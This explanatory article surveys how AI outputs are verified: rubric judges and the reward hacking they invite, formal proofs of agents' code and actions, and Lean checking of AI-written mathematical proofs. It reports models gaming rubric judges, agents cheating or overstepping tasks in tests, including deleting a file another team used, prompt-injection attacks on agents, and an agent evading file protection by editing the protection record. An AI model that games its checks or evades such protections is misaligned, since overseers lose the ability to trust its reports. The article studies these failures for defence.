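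The better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out, so a long answer could earn more points for completeness than it lost for errors.

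These results are limited because the panel's models may share errors with the judges, and each setting had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not change the rubrics to test whether the weights caused the decline. Making factual accuracy a required check might help, but only if the judge could detect factual errors.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout* that quality can fall while the reward is still rising. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and tracked its answers on a separate medical benchmark. Scores from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

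Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All attempts at a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, but the same trick no longer reliably earns points. With about half of the criteria left out, the average science score late in training was 57.4%, compared with 50.4% for the full rubric, and the medical score was 30.1%, compared with 28.2%. Scores still declined during training, but by less. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more of the improvement, since even the model trained on full rubrics had reached 67.5% in science.

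Finding the peak normally requires a better judge, and the one Yang and colleagues used costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible substitute that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood, relative to the likelihood with the rubric, peaked within 100 training steps of when the panel's score did. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair a rubric's defects before training starts, and developers could combine it with these methods.

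Models do not exploit every flaw in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. The model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers, because the algorithm then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Models that had exploited a flaw also did worse on a test of following instructions, scoring between 23.7% and 27.3%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained without a planted flaw.

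### Does every fixed verifier eventually fail?

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward can remain effective as a model improves, so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the model. Their experiments show only that some fixed verifiers helped at first and then stopped being useful. Without the monitor, the agent's clean solutions declined late in training, although many of its patches still passed the tests. The static web judges also rewarded increasingly long code. Yang and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues with the weaker judge, independently found the same pattern.

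Other fixed verifiers kept working until the experiments ended. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts on the rubrics still tracked the panel's at the end of training, and the Qwen Team's own interactive judge gave stable results. Longer training or a stronger model might have exposed weaknesses in both, but nobody has shown that this is inevitable.

The experiments also do not test the proposed remedy directly. The monitor's list of patterns grew during training, but the Qwen Team did not compare it with a monitor whose list stayed fixed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from updating the monitor rather than from having one at all.

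The general conclusion rests on argument. Every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, and training rewards a model for exploiting whatever the proxy leaves out. The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour meets a given non-trivial condition. A verifier can still avoid accepting wrong work by rejecting any program it cannot assess. Some tasks, such as sudoku, also have complete specifications, so a correct checker remains correct however good the solver becomes.

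Even a perfect verifier provides no training signal once the model solves every task, because all the rewards in a group are then equal and every advantage is zero. The Qwen Team call this saturation and treat it as another reason to improve the verifier. But if the verifier is already perfect, harder tasks are enough to restore the signal.

Current models also differ greatly in how often they exploit a scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests from December 2026 in which the safety company Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios where they could cheat or overstep their task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The low rates show that developers can release agents that seldom take such shortcuts in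 tests, but they don't show whether this is due to better verifiers or some other part of training.

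## Formal verification of agents' code and actions

Better verifiers and training can make an agent's mistakes rarer, but a formal proof can rule some mistakes out completely, provided someone can state the requirement mathematically and the statement matches the real situation.

### What a proof adds to testing

Suppose an agent writes a function that decides how much of a refund request to pay. It receives three amounts in whole cents: what the customer paid, what the shop has already refunded, and what the customer now requests. The agent's first version is:

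if requested > paid, return paid − refunded; otherwise return requested

The specification has two parts. The precondition states what the function may assume about its inputs, and the postcondition states what it must guarantee about the result:

precondition: 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid, and requested ≥ 0

postcondition: 0 ≤ result ≤ paid − refunded

A developer tests the function on a customer who paid $100. With nothing refunded so far, a request for $60 returns $60, and a request for $150 returns $100. With $40 already refunded, a request for $150 returns $60. All three results are right. But with $40 already refunded, a request for $80 returns $80, which brings the total refunded to $120 on a $100 payment.

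A program verifier can find this mistake with a constraint solver such as Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The verifier uses it to look for inputs that meet the precondition but make the code return a result that breaks the postcondition. Such inputs exist for the first version, and the solver can return one as a counterexample. Once the agent changes the test to "requested > paid − refunded", the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such inputs exist. If the request is larger than paid − refunded, the function returns exactly paid − refunded, which the precondition keeps from being negative. Otherwise it returns the request, which is at least zero and no larger than paid − refunded. These two cases cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test.

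Dafny is a programming language in which developers write preconditions and postconditions next to the code. Its verifier translates both into formulas that the Z3 solver checks. Verus works similarly for Rust programs, and Nagini for Python programs. Loops take more effort because someone usually has to supply a condition that stays true on every pass.

The proof guarantees only what the specification requires. A function that always returns zero also satisfies this postcondition, although it never refunds anybody. To exclude it, the developer could require the result to equal the smaller of the requested amount and paid − refunded. Even then, the proof would not show that the customer was entitled to a refund.

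### How guarantees combine

Suppose a second function sends the money, and its precondition is that the amount does not exceed paid − refunded. The first function's postcondition implies this, so the two proofs together guarantee that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. In general, if {P} A {Q} means that Q holds after program A whenever P held before it, then

{P} A {Q}, Q implies R, and {R} B {S} together give {P} A, then B {S}

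A developer can connect fifty proved components in this way and keep the full guarantee. Combining statistical verifiers gives no such guarantee, because their combined error rate depends on how much their errors overlap, which the developer has to measure.

The combined proof still requires the components to use their terms with the same meaning. If the first function counts cents and the second counts dollars, both proofs can be valid while the shop pays out a hundred times too much. The conditions must also still hold when the second function starts, so agents that share a daily spending limit have to check the limit and reserve the money in the same step.

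Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same approach for whole AI systems, dividing a requirement on the system into requirements on its components. This is difficult partly because many AI components have no formal specification. For example, nobody has precisely defined what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in a camera image. The paper cites methods that infer suitable conditions for each component from a requirement on the whole vehicle.

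### What Rice's theorem rules out

The Qwen Team cite Rice's theorem against fixed verifiers. Under the theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

For example, no verifier can always tell whether a program will ever refund more than the customer paid. Suppose one could. For any program Q that issues no refunds, we could write a new program that runs Q and then refunds a dollar more than the customer paid. The new program refunds too much exactly when Q finishes. The verifier could therefore always tell whether such a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

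The theorem rules out a universal verifier that always gives the right answer, but a proof about a particular program, such as the refund function, may still be possible. When a verifier finds no proof, the system can reject the program and ask the agent for a simpler one. The theorem does not apply to a finished run, because the run has a fixed number of steps to check.

Other theoretical limits concern time. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem quickly. But deciding whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, and solvers routinely do this for large formulas. Some checks may therefore take too long,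 while many useful ones remain practical.

### Proving the rule that guards an agent

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use proofs to check an agent's actions. A user writes a rule in ordinary language, for example that the agent cannot send emails to addresses outside the company. Before the agent runs, VeriGuard turns the rule into code:

1. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also lists the inputs the function needs and writes the preconditions and postconditions.
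2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation itself.
3. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the counterexample or error guides another revision, again up to a limit.

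While the agent runs, VeriGuard intercepts each action before it takes effect. A language model fills in the function's inputs from the agent's messages and data, and the function then allows or denies the action.

The proof covers the function but not the model that supplies its inputs. An example in VeriGuard's instructions shows the risk. The agent's task is to email alex@example.com and "Dona Jhonson", but the expected recipient list contains dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text of the task. A proved function would correctly approve this list if example.com were the company's domain, even if the agent then emailed Dona's private address.

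Agent Security Bench tests whether attackers can manipulate agents through planted instructions, false memories and hidden triggers. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. VeriGuard stopped all of them, and so did a language model that judged whether each action broke the rules. But the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% with the language model judge.

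Much of that advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. When it only blocked the offending tool call, the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. The agent completed 63.3% when VeriGuard also told it which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stopped an attack, though the proof could still matter for inputs that neither the tests nor the benchmark included.

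VeriGuard made no errors on a test of access to hospital databases. On a test of web agents, it blocked 99% of forbidden actions with GPT-4o, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were actually permitted. AGrail, a rival system in which a language model checks the rules, was more accurate on the web test (98.4% versus 95.1%).

### Proving a verdict on a finished run

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a solver to an agent's completed run. A language model first splits the user's request into questions about single facts. A program reads answers such as prices from structured data, and the model answers the remaining questions from the relevant part of the run. The system then writes the facts and rules in Dafny, and the solver, Z3, checks whether all the rules hold.

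In one example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March, and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The extracted facts lead to two checks:

total ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which holds

if flying, check-in ≥ arrival: 15 March ≥ 16 March, which fails

FormalJudge correctly rejects the booking, but the second rule contains a translation error. The user asked for the hotel to start on the day of arrival, but the rule only requires it to start no earlier than that. A hotel booking from 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 cannot detect this error because it receives only the formal rule, not the user's request. A wrong fact could also lead Z3 to approve a bad booking. If the model had misread the arrival date as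 15 March, Z3 would have approved the original booking.

The table shows how accurately three methods judged runs, averaged over seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge in each method:

| Benchmark | Model judge alone | Judge that writes and runs Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (users' requirements) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
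| Deceivers (fabricated results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The lead over Python more likely comes from asking the model narrow questions and showing it only the relevant evidence than from the mathematical guarantee, which is Zhou and colleagues' explanation. In the trip example, every fact is a fixed value, so Z3 has only one case to evaluate, and a Python program with the same facts and rules would return the same verdict.

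The figures also measure agreement with a panel of models, because the label treated as correct for each run was the majority verdict of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, so an error it shared with another panel member could count as a correct answer.

FormalJudge depended less on a strong judge than the other methods did. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model extracting the facts, it detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent with more than 90% accuracy. The accuracy of ordinary judges fell from between 78% and 85% on the smallest agents to between 62% and 71% on the largest. This may be partly because FormalJudge's rules use the agent's actions and their results, and ignore the agent's explanations. The remaining errors came mainly from splitting up requests and extracting facts, the two steps that the language model handles.

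### What a formal verdict still depends on

Even with a correct specification and correct facts, a formal verdict can be wrong if the software that produces it has a bug. Verus accepts a program when Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query about it. When a solver finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, anyone can check them, but an "unsatisfiable" result comes with no values to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) identifies five solvers, including Z3, that sometimes return this result wrongly. In one case, Z3 reported that no set could meet three conditions, although {0, 1, 2, 3} met them all. An agent in training could learn to exploit such errors.

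Philipp's remedy is to require a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a small program can check. Consider four statements about x and y:

(1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y

If x is false, statement 1 requires y to be true and statement 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. But then statements 3 and 4 contradict each other in the same way, so the four cannot all hold. The certificate lists the statements to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them and stays simple enough to verify.

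AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs, while a person reviewed the specifications. For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle, a program for developing and checking proofs, and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. Since Verus relies on Z3, they also used the checkers to certify Z3's answers about the checkers' own code. The system certified all 3,726 of Z3's answers for 20 software packages, and this took about as long as Verus's original verification. The packages were the three checkers and examples from Philipp's earlier tutorial and from an agent, so the result does not predict how much of other developers' code the system can handle.

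Philipp lists what a verdict still depends on and what the system no longer has to trust. In simplified form, the list is:

| Still trusted | No longer trusted |
|---|---|
| Specifications, including the Rust checkers' copies of the Isabelle definitions | Agents' code, tests and reports |
| Isabelle's proof-checking core and code generator, and several compilers | Solvers' answers |
| The first stages of Verus's translation, and its standard library | The last stage of Verus's translation, which writes the questions for Z3 |
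| Programs that read the input and print the verdict | Certificates |
| Tools that stop agents from changing specifications or hiding unproved assumptions | Programs that match questions with solver runs |

A second, more detailed list covers each kind of certificate. For example, it records that questions about fixed-width binary numbers have only one checker instead of two, and that 87 proofs in Verus's standard library still depend on trusting Z3. The specifications and their Rust copies total about 5,100 lines. The programs that read inputs, run the reference checkers and print verdicts add roughly 8,500 lines of trusted code that no person reviewed. The guarantee also assumes that the hardware and operating system work correctly.

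One failure arose because two trusted components, one that validated Verus's translation and one that certified the solver's answer, read a specially crafted symbol differently. As a result, the system reported a false proof as both validated and certified. The coding agent's own tests had passed, and only an independent reviewing agent found the problem. In a related fault, the solver Sundance ignored commands that withdrew earlier assumptions, so it produced a valid proof about a different problem from the one in its input.

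Philipp also planted defects to see which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the surrounding tools had six weaknesses. In one, a changed program could print "verified" for a rejected proof. Agents could also edit a protected specification with ordinary shell commands. Philipp fixed these weaknesses, but an agent could still get around the protection by using Python to change both a protected file and the record used to protect it.

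Another weakness is that the specification forbids the checker from accepting a certificate for a false claim but does not require it to accept every valid certificate. A checker that rejected valid certificates whenever a hidden trigger was present would therefore satisfy the specification, just as a refund function that always returns zero satisfies the weak postcondition.

### Proof as a basis for AI safety

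Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal guarantees from software to the effects of advanced AI systems on the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it fails.

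Their main argument is that testing cannot provide enough confidence in a dangerous system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding harmful inputs, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it recognises a test. A proof would cover every situation in the world model, including those nobody had tested.

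In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that neural networks are far too large for current verification tools, and that treating their rounded numbers as exact would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant. This is a strong objection to proofs about a network's internal workings, but it does not apply to checking each program or action the network produces, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues also allow.

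The objection to world models is harder to answer. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model does not remove the problem, because developers still have to show that the model matches reality. For example, one proposal would require proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe for humans. That would take far more knowledge of biology than anyone has, since scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

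Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. Estimating ε requires real-world evidence, so the approach still depends partly on testing.

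They also argue that an AI would need accurate predictions to carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument applies to deliberate plans but much less to accidents, because a system can cause harm that neither it nor anyone else could have predicted.

How accurate a model must be depends on the opponent. Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, acknowledges in an online discussion that weak models are often good enough against people, but that a powerful AI would look for whatever the model leaves out. The systems that most need a guarantee would therefore also need the most accurate models.

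### Guarantees for robots, and effects on people

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds that formal verifiers can give strong guarantees when their rules, measurements and models of motion are accurate.

The simplest formal methods score a recorded or predicted movement against a rule written in temporal logic, a language for stating what must happen and when. If a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table, the score can be 0.25 minus the distance in metres, which is positive when the gripper obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. A simulator supplies the exact distance, but a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors, and an error in the estimate can change the score's sign. Some systems predict the robot's future movement and add a margin based on past prediction errors. That margin is reliable only if later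 cases resemble the earlier ones, and training the robot against the verifier can make them differ.

Other methods prove that a robot will stay out of danger. A control barrier function defines a set of safe states and proves that a robot starting in one of them can always remain in the set. The proof covers every movement allowed by the model of the robot's motion. Developers often approximate the function with a neural network, and the guarantee then needs a separate proof for the approximation. Wan and colleagues note that this proof was missing from the experiments on one prominent method.

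Reachability analysis instead calculates every position the robot could reach while following a plan, allowing for steering errors. The robot carries out the plan only if none of these positions overlaps an obstacle. In one such method, every plan ends with the robot braking to a stop, so if the robot finds no safe new plan, it stops by finishing the last one it verified. The method can reject safe plans because it overestimates where the robot might go.

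The same approach works near people without predicting what they will do. One safety layer lets a robot arm move only if it can stop before a nearby person could come within its range. This requires an upper bound on how fast people can move, but no model of their intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same strategy for human behaviour in general. The world model specifies a set of possible human actions, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them.

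This strategy is much harder to apply to an AI that affects people through words. Nobody has a useful limit on what a reader might believe or do after reading a message, and under a model that allowed every possible reaction, almost any message would count as unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm.

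They therefore also suggest narrower goals that need little or no model of society, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Even this guarantee would have to cover the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their components. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not expect it to replace machine learning, which will still do some tasks better than any program that people can specify and verify.

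## AI-written proofs checked by machine

Mathematics avoids most of the difficulties of formal checking in other fields. A theorem depends only on definitions and axioms, whereas checking whether a refund was proper requires facts about the customer, which a language model may extract wrongly. Mathematicians have already stated many open problems precisely, so a specification often exists before anyone finds a proof. Rejected proofs also do no harm, so the generator can fail any number of times.

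Under these conditions a filter can be very effective. Suppose one in a million of a model's attempted proofs is correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and one in a billion wrong ones. About 99.9% of the accepted proofs are then correct. If the checker accepted 20% of wrong proofs, only about one in 220,000 accepted proofs would be correct. This calculation assumes the checker's errors are accidental, but a model may search for a flaw in the checker.

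### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Every mathematical statement in Lean is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Users usually write shorter commands instead of the object itself, or have an AI write them, and Lean's front end expands the commands into a complete object. The kernel, a small part of Lean, then checks the proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the statement. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that this design suits AI-written proofs because only the kernel needs to be trusted, not whatever produced the proof.

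Proofs can build on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines. Nobody will read that many lines, so confidence in such a proof has to come from the checks.

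### Four questions about a proof

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

| Question | Example of a failure | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The code proves a weaker theorem | A person who knows Lean and the subject |
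| Does the code compile? | A step of the proof is missing | Lean, on a large enough computer |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | The code alters a definition or adds an axiom | A comparison program |
| Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | The kernel accepts a contradiction | Other kernels |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and it compiles. This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, since it can have a valid proof.

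Comparing the statements can take a lot of work when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. If a wrong definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that made the list too broad could go unnoticed.

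Answering the second question mostly takes computing power. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which compiled only on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling AI-written code in a sandbox is also wise, because Lean code can run other programs during compilation and could in theory delete files.

The third question arises because Lean is so flexible. A library can change notation, and a malicious one can change how Lean interprets a theorem's statement. Lean's manual, in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For these it recommends a program called `comparator`, which works as follows:

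1. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file called the challenge.
2. `comparator` compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data, which cannot run any code.
3. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the proved statement matches the challenge, and one or more kernels check the proof.

Lean can also list the axioms a theorem depends on. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones. If an author has skipped part of the proof with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes an extra axiom.

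`comparator` also helps with the fourth question, because it can run kernels other than Lean's own. None of this settles the first question, because a person still has to write the challenge correctly. The Lean Language Reference warns that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the statement someone intended.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them (roughly 325) with Lean code. Buzzard puts the number of theorems with code at 290, perhaps lower because some results have more than one paper. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, with no restriction on dimension, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

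OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved every main theorem, and Buzzard had the impression that the company published the collection while some formalisations were still incomplete. Even so, a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. A kernel would reject a proof that depended on such an error. But the retractions don't show how much more reliable the papers with code are, because nobody has checked both groups equally thoroughly. In mid-November, many of the papers with code had still not gone through all four of Buzzard's tests, although he had no reason to expect any of them to fail.

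### A false proof that passed two kernels

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was written with AI assistance and contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

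Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). It affected definitions in which a type refers to itself inside another type, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified auxiliary version. Some of the original's parameters could be missing from that version, and the kernel then never checked them. Someone could hide a malformed expression in one of those parameters and use it to derive a contradiction, from which ordinary logic allows any statement to be proved. Lean's front end would have caught the expression, but the proof sent it straight to the kernel.

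The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean's kernel did not check, but an unrelated bug made it accept one kind of malformed expression. Lean's kernel would have rejected such an expression anywhere else, so the proof passed both kernels because it put the expression in those parameters.

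Two independently written kernels therefore made the attack harder, but multiplying their error rates works only for accidental errors, and an author can look for a proof that exploits a bug in each. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so an up-to-date copy would have stopped the proof. Kumar could not rule out that the AI had seen the public report of that bug. Another kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its developers had based this part on Lean's own kernel and copied the bug.

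Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was harsher. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported several. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson also complained that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. Lean's developers seem to agree at least in part, since they are now working on simpler kernels.

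### What a Lean verdict still depends on

Even when `comparator` and several kernels accept a proof, The Lean Language Reference lists five things that a user still has to trust:

- Lean's logic is consistent.
- `comparator` itself works correctly.
- The sandbox is secure.
- No bug affects all of the kernels at once.
- The statement in the challenge file means what its author intended.

Newer kernels provide better evidence on two of these. In October 2026 Lean began shipping with four additional kernels, which users can run together in a "paranoid" mode. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. The proof covers both Lean's logic and programming mistakes in con-leche, but not the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. For that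 reason there is also a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in one compiler is unlikely to exist in the other.

Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a flaw in that kernel could in principle undermine it. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) provides separate evidence about the logic alone. It proves that, for a large class of statements about numbers, Lean's logic can prove exactly what standard set theory can prove with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

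Like judges on a panel, kernels that resemble each other don't give fully independent verdicts. Con-ron uses the same algorithm as con-leche, and lean4lean closely follows the official kernel. Agreement between nanoda and con-leche is better evidence, because nanoda had a separate developer and con-leche has a proof.

Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof of a significant result will pass `comparator` and still turn out to be flawed. For the specialist who predicts this to win, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss the proof, and finding the flaw must take at least 48 hours. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement.

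The argument for this prediction is that developers want to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and models trained against a verifier often learn to cheat it. The other bettor, who reviews Lean code for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating but thinks experts will notice quickly, because exploits need unusual code and the exported proof is inert data that people can inspect in many ways. This bettor concedes that the argument applies less to misstated theorems, which may be the easier way to fool people, because adding kernels doesn't prevent them.

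There is little evidence yet of models cheating Lean on their own initiative. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. The bet can only count flaws that somebody finds, so even if the year passes without one, Lean may have accepted a false proof without anybody noticing.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the result of months of work with Claude. Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which encodes the prime numbers:

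if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper, so mathematicians had only the code to examine. Alpöge explained that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

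It took about a day to check. On November 21 the people who develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It answers Buzzard's questions in turn:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
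2. **Compilation.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The theorem proved.** Volunteers wrote a file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, `comparator` and a mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
4. **The kernel.** Lean's official kernel accepted the exported proof, and so did con-leche, con-ron and several checkers written by third parties in different programming languages.

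The first answer is the strongest part of the case. Few AI-written proofs have a statement that experts approved independently of the proof. Without that approval, the proof could be of the wrong theorem, no matter how many kernels accept it.

Other mathematicians published details of their own checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also found that 8,322 compiled Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, which rules out a tampered library. Nanoda checked the whole exported proof in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo with the same result.

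Both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks, so an agent from the company behind the proof also helped to verify it. Kernels checked whether the proof was right, and anybody can rerun them without Claude. The company's involvement would be a serious weakness if Claude had made that judgement instead.

On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. This compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original. Rubinstein ran it through the paranoid mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. `comparator` could not use its sandbox on the Waterloo computers, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result.

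### What a readable proof would add

The checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do little to explain why. Mathematicians want the reasons partly because the methods in a proof can be used to solve other problems. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it will take years to extract the ideas from the code. A readable proof would also let experts confirm the result without relying on Lean.

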